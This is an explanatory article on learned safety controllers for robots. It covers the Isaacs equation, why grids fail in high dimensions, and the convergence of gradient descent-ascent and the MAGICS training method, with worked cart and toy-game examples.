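# What convergence guarantees for learned safety controllers say about robot safety

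## Learned safety controllers and three kinds of guarantee

A safety controller is a control policy whose only aim is to keep a robot out of failure states, such as a fall or a collision. A separate task policy handles the robot's job, such as walking down a corridor or carrying a parcel, and the safety controller takes over when the task policy is about to cause a failure. Engineers can compute the best possible safety controller for simple machines, but not for a legged robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. Researchers therefore train neural networks instead, often in a simulator where a second network learns to push the robot over.

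A few of these training methods come with a proof of convergence. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training with its algorithm, also called MAGICS, settles at an equilibrium between the controller and its adversary if it starts close enough to one. If the proof is right, does that mean the robot is safe?

The convergence proof is about the weights of some neural networks. Using it to show that a robot behaves safely, for example when someone shoves it, takes several steps, and each step needs its own argument.

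### States, disturbances and failures

The state of a robot, written x, is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what the robot does next: positions, angles, speeds. The control u is whatever the robot can set at each control cycle, such as motor torques. The disturbance d covers everything else that moves the state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, count wind, motor wear and plain modelling error among the disturbances. A function f, the dynamics, ties the three together:

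x' = f(x, u, d)

where x' is the state one time step later. The engineer states a bound on d, and every guarantee that follows holds only inside that bound.

The failure set contains the states the robot must never enter. A safety margin g(x) assigns each state a number that is negative exactly when the state is a failure. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a quadruped simulation in which failure means that a monitored corner of the torso comes within 10 cm of the ground. The height of the lowest monitored corner minus 10 cm would therefore serve as a margin. The disturbance in this simulation is a force of up to 50 newtons, applied anywhere on the torso in any direction.

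The safety value of a state, V(x), is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts there and the best controller faces the worst disturbance. The states where V(x) is zero or more form the robust safe set. From any of them, some controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance does within its bound. A state can have a positive margin now and still be outside this set. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

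A probabilistic guarantee is weaker than one that must hold whatever the disturbance does. It assumes a distribution over disturbances and allows failure with some small probability. Hsu and colleagues think this is appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner but risky for a self-driving car, where the events that matter most may be so rare that a statistical assessment misses them.

### The Isaacs equation

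To find V by trying every possible future would take forever. The Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who worked on differential games at RAND in the 1950s, replaces that search with a condition on one time step:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

V(f(x, u, d)) is the safety value of the next state. The minimum over d picks the disturbance that makes the next state as bad as possible, and the maximum over u picks the control that leaves the robot best off after that. Because the minimum sits inside the maximum, the imagined adversary sees the control before choosing the disturbance. This advantage is deliberate, since a robot that stays safe despite it will also be safe against a weaker adversary that lacks it.

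The outer minimum with g(x) makes this an equation about safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, adds up rewards over time, so later good moments can offset a bad one. Here, the value can never exceed the current margin, and since the same holds at every later step, the worst moment of the whole future determines the value.

The MAGICS paper starts from a longer version of the equation, for robots that must also reach a target. For safety training, it drops the target term from the quantity the network learns.

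### A cart that has to stop

A cart rolls towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it at up to 4 m/s², and a disturbance, such as an unexpected slope, can accelerate it forward at up to 1 m/s². The state consists of the distance p to the wall and the speed v towards it. The cart fails if it passes the wall, so the margin is p.

At worst the cart slows by 4 − 1 = 3 m/s², and stopping from speed v takes v²/(2·3) metres. At 3 m/s that comes to 9/6 = 1.5 m. Once stopped, the cart stays put, since the brakes are stronger than the push. So for a cart moving towards the wall

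V(p, v) = p − v²/6

and the robust safe set is every state with p at least v²/6. At 3 m/s and 2 m from the wall the value is 0.5: braking hard, the cart stops half a metre short even if the push never lets up. At 1.2 m the value is −0.3. The cart hasn't hit anything and its margin is a comfortable-looking 1.2 m, but no controller can guarantee to save it. Without any push it would need only 9/8 = 1.125 m and would stop in time. Whether that state is "safe" depends on the bound the engineer wrote down.

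These numbers satisfy the Isaacs equation. The cart starts at 2 m and 3 m/s. After a tenth of a second with full brakes and full push, its speed is 2.7 m/s, its distance is 1.715 m, and its new value is 1.715 − 7.29/6 = 0.5. The smaller of 0.5 and the starting margin of 2 is 0.5, which equals the cart's starting value.

### Why grids give out

A formula is enough for a cart, but most machines have no such formula. The standard method for them is to lay a grid over the state space, store a value at each grid point and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The result is about as trustworthy as anything in the field. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid solution as the ground truth for grading the other methods.

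Grids become impractical as state variables are added because each one multiplies the number of points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives an example with 101 points per coordinate. Two state variables need 10,201 points, which is manageable, but six need more than a trillion, and storing a single number at each would take several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two state variables per joint, an angle and a speed, so three joints are enough to reach six. To compute the ground truth for a simplified car with five state variables, the tutorial used a grid of about 159 million points, even though the speed and turn-rate axes had fewer than 20 points each. Finer grids also require shorter time steps, which multiplies the computation again.

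The tutorial puts the practical limit at six state variables on standard hardware, and both the MAGICS paper and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) put it at five or six. Engineers can sometimes handle more variables by splitting a system into smaller pieces or by controlling a simplified model of it. The quadruped in the MAGICS experiments has 36 state variables. With 101 points per variable, its grid would have roughly 10^72 points, so faster computers won't make the computation practical.

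### Three networks in place of a table

Neural networks replace the table. A critic network takes a state, a control and a disturbance and estimates the safety value. A controller network outputs the control, and a disturbance network outputs the disturbance. All three are trained together in simulation. The simulator produces short transitions, each made up of a state, a control, a disturbance and the next state. An optimiser adjusts the critic to reduce the difference between the two sides of the Isaacs equation on those transitions. At the same time, it adjusts the controller to raise the critic's output and the disturbance network to lower it. This doesn't require an explicit formula for f, because the simulator only has to return the next state.

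The critic learns from a discounted version of the equation above because, according to the tutorial, repeated updates with the exact version are not guaranteed to converge to a single answer. Discounting treats each step as if it had a small chance of ending the episode. As that chance shrinks to zero, the discounted value approaches the true one.

The pushes are learned, but the limit on their strength is set beforehand. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), the disturbance policy is learned while "the admissible uncertainty itself is prescribed". The grid can also be replaced without reinforcement learning. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train a value network with a different method and report accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80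 dimensions.

The tutorial measures how much accuracy is lost in the switch for one car, in a setting without disturbances. It compares each method's safe set with the grid solution and reports the false-safe rate, the rate at which a method labels unsafe states as safe. Reinforcement learning averaged 1.45% when the network received the car's position in fixed coordinates, and 0.22% when it received the position relative to the track. These errors are small but in the dangerous direction, and they could be counted only because a grid solution existed. The tutorial's second car, with seven state variables, had no grid solution for comparison.

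### What a safety filter does

A robot usually runs these networks inside a safety filter, a run-time process that checks the task policy's actions and passes or corrects them. A filter has a fallback policy for keeping the robot safe, a monitor that determines whether a proposed action is acceptable, and a rule for intervening when it isn't. In the simplest design, the monitor checks whether the next state would still have a value of zero or more under the worst disturbance. If it would, the filter passes the task policy's action unchanged; otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

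The cart is again 2 m from the wall, moving toward it at 3 m/s, and its task policy commands it to coast. After a tenth of a second of coasting under full push, the cart would be 1.695 m from the wall, moving at 3.1 m/s, with a value of about 0.09. That is positive, so the filter lets it coast. Another tenth of a second of coasting would bring the value to about −0.33, so the filter brakes instead. If the push continues, the cart stops about 9 cm from the wall.

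With the exact value, intervening at the last moment is sound and leaves the task policy as much freedom as possible. An estimated value makes it riskier, because if the critic's estimate is 10 cm too high everywhere, the filter can admit states from which the cart needs up to 10 cm more room than it has. Oh and colleagues saw a similar problem in their simulated quadruped. Over 50 trials against a trained adversary, the robot stayed safe in 16% of runs with no filter and in 38% with a filter that switches at the last moment. They attribute the failures to approximation error that late intervention makes worse. A filter that also used learned networks, but corrected the task policy earlier and more gently, kept the robot safe in every run.

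When the monitor uses a value, the critic matters as much as the controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), for example, uses MAGICS to train a fallback policy, an adversary and a critic for a competitive game between robots, then puts the fallback policy and the critic into the filter. A convergence guarantee for the training therefore supports the filter only if it establishes something useful about both the fallback policy and the critic.

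### "Equilibrium" and "local"

Two words in the convergence theorem invite a misreading, because both also have a natural meaning for the physical robot.

In the theorem, an equilibrium is a resting point of the learning process. Roughly, it is a setting of the network weights at which no small change to the disturbance network makes things worse for the robot, and no small change to the controller makes things better once the disturbance has responded. This is unrelated to what roboticists more often mean by the word, which is a balance point of the machine, such as a pendulum standing upright and motionless. Hsu and colleagues point out in an aside on stability that even physical equilibrium isn't the same as safety. The pendulum in Oh and colleagues' experiments fails when it tilts more than 60 degrees from upright, so hanging straight down counts as a failure even though the pendulum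 is balanced there. It can also stay safe without settling at a balance point, by swinging back and forth within the 60-degree limit.

"Local" is easy to misread in the same way. The theorem guarantees convergence from a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. That neighbourhood is a set of network weights, not a set of postures close to the robot's normal standing posture. Each setting of the weights determines what the controller does in every state the robot could be in.

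The cart illustrates this difference. Suppose its controller has a single adjustable number k, and brakes fully whenever p is at most k·v² and otherwise coasts. The smallest k that protects the whole robust safe set is 1/6. "Local" in the theorem's sense would mean that training starts with k near the value where it settles, and would not specify how far the cart starts from the wall. If k settled at 0.1, training would have converged, but a cart arriving at 3 m/s would start to brake 0.9 m from the wall and, under full push, hit it at about 1.9 m/s.

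### Three statements, three views

So the opening question runs together three separate statements.

"The algorithm converges" is about a sequence of network weights. It can be true of a controller that drives into walls.

"The policy is safe in the model" is a claim about trajectories. It specifies a set of starting states from which no disturbance within the bound can take the robot to failure. For the cart, the claim would cover every state with p at least v²/6. It doesn't depend on training. A hand-written rule that always brakes satisfies it, and so does a robot that never moves, though that robot is less useful. A learned policy doesn't gain this property just from the equation it was trained on. Wang and colleagues write in their tutorial that learned certificates and policies "carry no guarantee" because of approximation errors. Oh and colleagues, whose filter relies on such networks,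 also turn to separate verification after training.

"The robot is safe in the world" adds the claim that the model and its bound cover what the robot will meet, an assumption the sim-to-real gap can break. If the slope under the cart pushes at 2 m/s² instead of 1, the cart needs 2.25 m to stop from 3 m/s. If it starts to brake 1.5 m from the wall, as the correct solution of the model prescribes, it hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s. Hsu and colleagues treat such assumptions as part of a robot's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it has to work. On their reading, a guarantee holds only under those conditions and does not promise absolute safety.

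Researchers disagree about where in this chain a guarantee should apply. Some think convergence to an equilibrium is the right foundation, because without it nobody can say what problem a trained controller solves. Others think the guarantee must cover the finished controller, however the training went, through a proof or a check that runs alongside it. A third group thinks safety has to be measured as a failure rate over trials, with a statistical bound on how far the true rate could exceed the observed one.

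## Why adversarial training can fail to settle, and what unequal learning rates change

A safety argument that relies on an equilibrium holds only if training reaches that equilibrium. Early methods for training a controller against a learned adversary did not guarantee this. The best known, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), aimed to produce controllers that keep working when a real robot's friction or mass differs from the simulator's. It treated the difference as an extra force and trained a second network to apply it. On a simulated two-legged walker, for example, the adversary pushed on both feet. The controller received the ordinary reward for the task, and the adversary received its negative.

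The controller network trained for a while against a frozen adversary network, then the adversary trained against a frozen controller, and this cycle was to be "repeated until convergence". In the experiments it ran for a preset number of rounds, 100 or 500 depending on the task, and the paper does not prove that more rounds would have led to convergence. Still, on four of the five simulated tasks, the average over 50 training runs beat a standard method that had no adversary, even when nothing disturbed the robot at test time. The fifth task was too easy to separate the two methods. Pinto and colleagues warned that very strong adversarial forces make learning unstable. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) described their method as one of the most popular ways to handle an uncertain environment.

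### Taking turns on a system with one state variable

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same turn-taking on about the simplest control problem there is, a linear system with a quadratic cost. Their example has a single state variable x, a control u and a disturbance w:

x' = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

The cost at each step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The controller lowers the total cost and the disturbance raises it. The minus sign charges the disturbance for its effort, so a bigger push has to do enough damage to pay for itself. Each player has one adjustable number, K for the controller and L for the disturbance, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Substituting these gives

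x' = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)x

The state decays to zero if and only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. At the game's equilibrium, K is −5.4957 and L is 0.8834, so the bracket is about 0.36.

Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. The bracket is 0.63, so the system is stable. Training then improves the disturbance while the controller stays fixed. The cost keeps rising with L until about L = 2.47, where the bracket reaches 1 and the state no longer decays. No best disturbance exists, so training fails before the controller's first update. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients and a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, so neither noise nor large steps can explain the failure.

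Starting at K = −6.6 avoids this problem but runs into another. A best disturbance exists, at L = −2.5606, and the system stays stable under it. But when the controller then improves against that frozen disturbance, K climbs to about −2.92, where the bracket again reaches 1. With L frozen at −2.5606, the disturbance's effort subtracts about 13.6x² from the cost at every step, while the state and the control add (1 + K²)x². Once K rises above about −3.55, the total is negative, and a larger state means a lower cost. The controller then minimizes its cost by letting the state grow without bound, because the frozen disturbance keeps incurring an effort penalty that an updated one would avoid.

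Zhang and colleagues propose changing both the updates and the starting point. After every small step of the controller, the disturbance trains all the way to its best response. The starting controller must be one for which a best response exists and leaves the system stable. In control engineering, the test for this is whether the H-infinity norm, which measures how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance into cost, is below 1. Their formula gives a norm of about 1.33 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. They prove that if the starting controller passes, every later controller passes too and training converges to the equilibrium. If the starting controller fails, they lower the norm first. When they did this from K = −4.6, even training in short alternating turns converged.

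This proof relies on the system being linear, where every resting point of training is an equilibrium of the game. That isn't guaranteed with neural networks, and training the disturbance to completion after each controller step would be very slow. A faster way to keep the disturbance close to its best response is to train both networks at once and give the disturbance a higher learning rate.

### Gradient descent-ascent

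Let θ stand for the controller's weights, ψ for the disturbance's weights and J for the score they fight over. In safety training, J is roughly the critic's estimate of the safety value, averaged over sampled states. Gradient descent-ascent updates both sets of weights at every step:

θ ← θ + α ∂J/∂θ

ψ ← ψ − τα ∂J/∂ψ

Each step moves the controller in the direction that increases J and the disturbance in the direction that decreases it. The learning rate α sets the size of the controller's steps, and the timescale separation τ is the ratio between the two learning rates, so the networks learn equally fast when τ = 1. Wang and colleagues use this rule in MAGICS to train the controller and the disturbance, and they add the critic as a third player with its own learning rule.

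The updates stop at a critical point, where both gradients are zero, but this can be a bad place to stop. For example, the disturbance could be at a local maximum of J, where any small change to its pushes would hurt the robot more.

### Which resting points count as equilibria

The second derivatives separate the good critical points from the bad ones. With one weight per player, and the critical point at zero, the score nearby is approximately

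J = aθ²/2 + bθψ + cψ²/2

plus a constant. Here a is the curvature the controller faces, c is the curvature the disturbance faces, and b measures how much each player's move changes the other's gradient.

A local Nash equilibrium is a point where neither player can gain by making a small change while the other stays fixed. It is strict when a is negative and c is positive. Local Nash equilibrium is the natural standard when the two players move simultaneously. In safety training the disturbance moves second, so the controller should be judged by the score after the disturbance has responded.

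If c is positive, the best response to a small θ is ψ = −bθ/c. Putting this into J leaves

J = (a − b²/c)θ²/2

so the controller has nothing to gain from moving if a − b²/c is negative. A strict local minimax equilibrium therefore satisfies four conditions:

- ∂J/∂θ = 0 and ∂J/∂ψ = 0
- c > 0
- a − b²/c < 0

For networks with many weights, a, b and c become matrices of second derivatives, A, B and C. The second-order conditions then require C to be positive definite, meaning that J curves upwards in every direction the disturbance can move. They also require the Schur complement A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ to be negative definite, meaning that J curves downwards in every direction the controller can move. Wang and colleagues flip the controller's signs in their matrix, so their Schur complement should be positive definite, but the definition printed in their paper has it negative, which appears to be a slip.

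Since b²/c can't be negative, every strict local Nash equilibrium also meets the minimax conditions. The reverse isn't true, and Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that Nash is the wrong target for most adversarial training. One of their examples is the score sin(x + y), where x is chosen to lower the score and y to raise it. This game has no local Nash equilibrium, because changing y can raise the score at every point except a crest, and changing x can lower it there. If x is chosen first, the game is easy to solve, because y can then be moved to the nearest crest whatever x is.

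Jin and colleagues show that the best overall solution under the minimax definition can fail to be a critical point. In their example, the score is 0.2xy − cos y, with y kept to a bounded range, and x is again chosen to lower it. The best choice for x is 0, where the score is highest at two values of y, π and −π. Moving x in either direction raises the score at one of them. But at either value alone, the gradient for x isn't zero, so gradient descent-ascent with a single adversary can't settle at this solution. A robot that is equally vulnerable to shoves from the left and right could plausibly have the same problem.

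### A two-weight example

Take the score

J = θ²/2 + 2θψ + ψ²/2

which the controller raises by changing θ and the disturbance lowers by changing ψ. The only critical point is the origin. There a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, so c is positive and a − b²/c = 1 − 4 = −3. The origin is a strict local minimax equilibrium.

The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because a is positive. With ψ fixed at 0, the score is θ²/2, so the controller can raise it by moving θ in either direction. If the controller and the disturbance took turns, θ would move away from 0 without limit. If the disturbance can respond to the controller's move, it chooses ψ = −2θ. The score is then −3θ²/2, so any move away from the origin lowers it.

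Whether gradient descent-ascent finds the origin depends on τ. For small learning rates, the weights move like a continuous flow in which θ changes at the rate θ + 2ψ and ψ changes at the rate −τ(2θ + ψ). The matrix of this flow is

[[1, 2], [−2τ, −τ]]

Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is 1 − τ, and its determinant is −τ + 4τ = 3τ. A flow in two variables converges to the origin from every starting point when the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is positive for every τ, so the flow converges only if τ exceeds 1, which makes the trace negative.

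| τ | Trace | Determinant | Motion of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Spiral outwards, 3.7 times as far from the origin after each turn |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Go round a closed loop forever |
| 2 | −1 | 6 | Spiral inwards, at 27% of the distance after each turn |
| 14 | −13 | 42 | Move in without spiralling |
| 20 | −19 | 60 | Move in without spiralling, but more slowly than at 14 |

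After three turns at τ = 0.5, the weights are about 50 times as far from the equilibrium as when they started, while at τ = 2, with the same score, equilibrium and starting point, they are about 50 times closer. When the disturbance learns slowly, the controller improves its score against outdated pushes, overshoots, and then has to reverse once the disturbance catches up.

The learning rate α also matters, because real training takes steps of finite size. At τ = 2, the weights converge only if α is below 1/6. At τ = 1, they don't converge at any learning rate, because each step lands slightly outside the closed loop and the weights drift away.

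The last two rows show that a faster disturbance eventually stops helping. Once the disturbance is almost always at its best response, the controller is climbing the curve −3θ²/2, and that curve limits its speed. The slower part of the error shrinks at rate 6 when τ = 14 and at rate 4 when τ = 20. For very large τ, the rate approaches 3, the size of the Schur complement.

### The threshold theorem

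Fiez and Ratliff proved in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) that the same pattern holds for networks of any size. Their theorem covers critical points where neither C nor the Schur complement is singular, meaning that neither has a direction of zero curvature. Each such point has a finite threshold τ* above which it is stable if and only if it is a strict local minimax equilibrium. "Stable" means that the flow returns to the point after any small displacement. The step-by-step algorithm then converges to the point too, if the learning rate is small enough and the algorithm starts close enough. The paper extends the convergence result to noisy gradients, if the errors average out to zero and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

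The proof starts by linearising. Close to a critical point, the learning process behaves like a linear flow with the matrix

[[A, B], [−τBᵀ, −τC]]

and the flow is stable when all the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts. For very large τ, the eigenvalues split into two groups. The slow ones approach the eigenvalues of the Schur complement and describe a controller that climbs while the disturbance keeps up. The fast ones approach −τ times the eigenvalues of C and describe the disturbance homing in on its best response. All of them have negative real parts exactly when the Schur complement is negative definite and C is positive definite, which are the second-order conditions for a strict local minimax equilibrium.

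That covers the case of an infinite ratio, which Jin and colleagues had already proved. Fiez and Ratliff point out that control theorists knew an equivalent result decades earlier, from systems that combine fast and slow parts. But no one can program an infinite ratio, so the new contribution was extending the result to a finite one.

Eigenvalues change continuously with τ, so the point can lose stability only if some eigenvalue's real part passes through zero as it goes from negative to positive. Fiez and Ratliff construct a polynomial in τ that equals zero whenever this happens. The polynomial has finitely many roots, so no crossing can occur above its largest positive root, τ*. A point that is stable for very large τ is therefore stable for every τ above τ*. In the two-weight example, the polynomial is the trace, 1 − τ, and its only root is 1.

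The condition about zero curvature is needed because, with the score J = θψ, neither player faces any curvature and the weights circle the origin at every ratio of learning rates. Fiez and Ratliff discuss a toy image-generating model that behaves this way. Adding a small penalty on large ψ stops the circling, because the penalty supplies the missing curvature.

Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio, so their threshold is zero. With one weight per player, the reason is that the trace a − τc is negative whenever a is negative and c is positive. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that, in their simulations, updating both players at once with equal step sizes worked well from most starts that passed their test. The stability of Nash equilibria may be part of the reason, because the resting points in their problem are all Nash equilibria.

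### Getting rid of false equilibria

Equal learning rates can also make training settle where it shouldn't. Consider a different score:

J = −θ²/2 + θψ − ψ²/4

The origin is again the only critical point, but now c is −1/2. With θ at 0, the score is −ψ²/4, so the disturbance is at the score's maximum and could do more harm by moving either way. At τ = 1 the trace is −0.5 and the determinant is 0.5, so training converges to this point anyway. An engineer watching the run would see the weights settle and the controller score well, because the disturbance had stopped where it did the least harm. The trace is τ/2 − 1, so above τ = 2 the point repels the weights and training can no longer settle there.

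Fiez and Ratliff prove the general result that if a critical point is stable at equal learning rates but is not a strict local minimax equilibrium, it is unstable at every learning-rate ratio τ above some finite value. They also tested a game with one such false equilibrium and two genuine ones. From the same starting point, training converged to the false equilibrium at τ = 0.75 and cycled around it at τ = 2. At τ = 5 and τ = 12, it converged to a genuine equilibrium.

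The ratio can also determine which genuine equilibrium training finds. In another of their games, with two weights, a run from (−10, −2) at equal learning rates ended at an equilibrium near (10.6, −9.0). At every larger ratio they tried, a run from the same point ended near (−11, −11), much closer to the start. So two teams that start from identical weights but use different ratios could both converge to a strict local minimax equilibrium and still end up with different controllers.

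None of this guarantees that a given run will converge. Fiez and Ratliff write that the neighbourhood of convergence "could be arbitrarily small". Outside it, the weights may cycle forever, however large the ratio of learning rates.

### Nobody knows the threshold in advance

Jin and colleagues showed that no fixed ratio is safe for all games. The two-weight example shows why. Suppose a = 100, b = 11 and c = 1. Then a − b²/c = 100 − 121 = −21, so the origin is still a strict local minimax equilibrium, but the trace is 100 − τ and the threshold is 100. A ratio of 50 would drive the weights away from the origin. Raising a and b further can raise the threshold without limit. This doesn't contradict Fiez and Ratliff, whose theorem provides a finite threshold for each equilibrium separately.

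Their formula gives the exact threshold when the equilibrium is known. In one four-variable game, the formula gave a threshold of 2. In simulation, the weights circled the equilibrium at a ratio of 2 and converged at 2.5 and above. But the formula requires the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which is the point training is meant to find.

Even if the equilibrium were known, the calculation would be infeasible for most networks. It requires the eigenvalues of a matrix whose row count is the number of controller weights times the number of disturbance weights. The walker networks that Pinto and colleagues trained were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units, but each had more than 5,000 weights, so their matrix would have over 25 million rows.

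In practice, people choose the ratio by trial. Fiez and Ratliff trained image-generating networks with ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and compared the pictures. A ratio of 4 gave the best results in most settings, and 8 was usually a little worse. This is a sensible way to tune a training run, but it can't confirm that the ratio is above the threshold for the equilibrium the run was approaching.

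## The view that convergence to an equilibrium is the right foundation

Training has to stop at some point so that someone can put the controller on a robot. If the weights are still cycling by then, stopping an hour later would have given the robot a different controller. Wang and colleagues developed MAGICS because they thought neural methods for robot safety "often lack convergence guarantees and solution interpretability".

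Proponents of this view start from the game behind the Isaacs equation. A controller that solves this game accounts for the worst disturbance by definition, and MAGICS keeps the equation's order of play, in which the disturbance responds to the controller.

Once the right game is set up, it still has to be solved. ISAACS, an earlier method for the same game (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023), alternates between updating the controller and the disturbance, each on its own gradient. Wang and colleagues warn that this may cause "non-convergent training behaviors" or leave training stuck at a poor saddle point. They add that the lack of a convergence guarantee can make training difficult and slow.

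Convergence also gives engineers a stand-in for the worst case, because the disturbance network at an equilibrium is a locally worst response to the controller. Oh and colleagues' filter has to check proposed actions against the worst disturbance at every time step. Searching over all disturbances would take too long, so the filter uses the output of a trained disturbance network instead. They cite the MAGICS theorem to justify calling this "a principled approximation". Because the filter considers actions that the equilibrium controller would never take, they first train the disturbance network further against a wide range of controllers.

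*Turning Safety into Competence* depends on convergence in a similar way. Its main theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could take the robot out of its robust safe set and leaves all other actions unchanged. If two competing robots with perfect filters reach a Nash equilibrium while the filters are on, neither can do better by changing to another safe strategy. An exact safety analysis would supply such a filter, and the paper uses MAGICS as a scalable approximation to that analysis.

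Whether a similar guarantee holds for imperfect filters is an open question. In the paper's simulated game between two quadrupeds, robots with the learned filter avoided safety violations in 90% of episodes. A perfect filter would have prevented every violation in episodes that began inside the robust safe set.

### Three networks and one nested problem

MAGICS adds a critic, with weights ω, to the contest between the controller and the disturbance, which are known as the actors. While they compete over the score J, the critic tries to reduce its own error, L. The whole problem is nested:

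choose ω to minimise L(ω, θ, ψ),

where θ maximises J(ω, θ, ψ),

where ψ minimises J(ω, θ, ψ)

In game theory terms, the critic leads, the controller follows and the disturbance moves last. The critic's weights are those that make its error smallest once the controller and disturbance have settled. The controller's weights are those that raise the score, given that the disturbance will respond. The disturbance's weights are those that lower the score most for any given critic and controller.

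In the safety version of the algorithm, L is the critic's average squared error in the discounted Isaacs equation. J is the critic's estimate of the safety value plus a term that rewards each actor for keeping its actions partly random. The randomness helps the actors explore, but rewarding it means that the theorem's equilibrium is for a slightly altered score rather than the safety value itself.

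In each training iteration, the critic takes a step that lowers L, and then the actors take gradient descent-ascent steps, with the disturbance learning τ times as fast as the controller. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping when the gradients of all three networks fall below small thresholds.

In the pseudocode, the actors train until they settle before the critic is updated again. The convergence theorem covers a version in which every network takes one step per round. In that version, the critic's learning rate shrinks faster than the actors' rates, so the actors have more and more time to adjust to each change in the critic.

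### Correcting the critic for the actors' response

An ordinary critic computes how its error changes with its own weights while the actors stay fixed. This leaves out part of the effect. The actors train on the critic's estimates, so a change to the critic leads them to behave differently, and the new behaviour changes the critic's error again. MAGICS includes this effect by using the total derivative:

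D_ωL = ∂L/∂ω + (dθ/dω)(∂L/∂θ) + (dψ/dω)(∂L/∂ψ)

The rates dθ/dω and dψ/dω describe how far the settled actors move when the critic changes. They can be calculated without retraining the actors after every change, which would be impractical. Both ∂J/∂θ and ∂J/∂ψ are zero when the actors have settled, and they must be zero again once the actors have settled after a change in the critic. Differentiating these two conditions with respect to ω gives linear equations that can be solved for the two rates.

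For full networks, the result is

D_ωL = ∇_ωL − h₁ᵀH⁻¹h₂

where H contains the second derivatives of J with respect to the actors' weights, h₁ contains the mixed second derivatives between the critic's weights and the actors', and h₂ is the gradient of L with respect to the actors' weights.

A small example with one weight per network shows the effect. Take

J = ωθ − θ²/2 + θψ + ψ²/2

L = (ω − 3)²/2 + 2θ²

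The actors settle where ω − θ + ψ = 0 and θ + ψ = 0, which gives θ = ω/2 and ψ = −ω/2. When ω rises by 1, θ rises by 1/2. An ordinary critic uses only ∂L/∂ω = ω − 3, so it stops at ω = 3, where θ is 1.5 and the error is 4.5. The corrected critic uses the total derivative, which adds (1/2)(4θ) = ω to give 2ω − 3, so it stops at ω = 1.5, where the error is 2.25.

The correction halves the error, but only by moving the actors. The first term of L rises from 0 to 1.125, but the smaller θ more than offsets this increase. A critic in a real run could in principle also reduce its error by moving the actors towards behaviour whose safety value is easier to estimate.

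The correction also takes a lot of computation, because H has one row for every weight in the two actors. In the variant of MAGICS used for robot safety, Wang and colleagues found that a gradient step with the full correction took about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and they used an approximation that cut this to about 1.8 times. The correction did seem to help, since controllers trained with it mostly won more often in simulated pendulum matches than controllers trained without it.

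### What Theorems 2 and 3 state

Theorem 2 is the general convergence result for MAGICS. It has five conditions:

- An equilibrium (ω*, θ*, ψ*) exists. All three gradients are zero there, and the second-order conditions hold for the critic as well as the actors.
- All three networks start inside some neighbourhood of that equilibrium.
- The ratio τ is above a finite threshold.
- The critic learns slowest, and its learning rate divided by the controller's shrinks to zero.
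- The gradients change smoothly with the weights, the critic's gradient is bounded, the sampling errors average out to zero, and the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule.

If all five hold, the weights converge to (ω*, θ*, ψ*) with probability 1 as the number of updates goes to infinity.

In a suitable schedule, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. The infinite sum allows the weights to move any distance, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of sampling noise fade. For example, the controller's rate at update n could be n^(−3/4) and the critic's could be 1/n. The critic's rate would then be a tenth of the controller's after 10,000 updates and a hundredth after 100 million. The disturbance's rate would stay τ times the controller's throughout.

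Theorem 3, the version for robot safety, replaces the general L and J with safety versions built from the discounted Isaacs equation and reaches the same conclusion under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues describe it as a direct consequence of Theorem 2, and the proof does not depend on any facts about failure, margins or robots. The same mathematics covers their simulated cheetah, where the goal is to run as far as possible and there is no failure set.

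The starting condition is stricter than for two players, because the critic must also begin near its equilibrium weights. Wang and colleagues mention that gradient descent-ascent can converge from any starting point in some two-player games, including those where the maximising player's objective is strongly concave, meaning it has a single well-defined peak. Neural networks don't generally produce objectives of this shape.

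The kind of equilibrium the theorem reaches is also somewhat unclear. In one version of the paper, Wang and colleagues call it a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader moves and the follower responds afresh at every time step, as in the Isaacs equation. In another version, they define a local Stackelberg equilibrium between whole policies, in which the controller commits to a policy for all states and the disturbance then chooses its own. They note that the two equilibria generally differ but can coincide in special cases. The later definition therefore connects the trained networks less strongly to the equation that defines safety.

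### How the proof works

The proof first holds the critic ω fixed, leaving only the two actors. Fiez and Ratliff's threshold theorem then gives a ratio τ above which the actors' equilibrium is stable. But the critic moves during training, and each critic defines a slightly different game with its own threshold, so Wang and colleagues limit how much the threshold can vary. For example, if the threshold is 5 at the equilibrium critic and changes by at most 20 per unit change in ω, a ratio above 7 is enough for every critic within 0.1 of the equilibrium critic.

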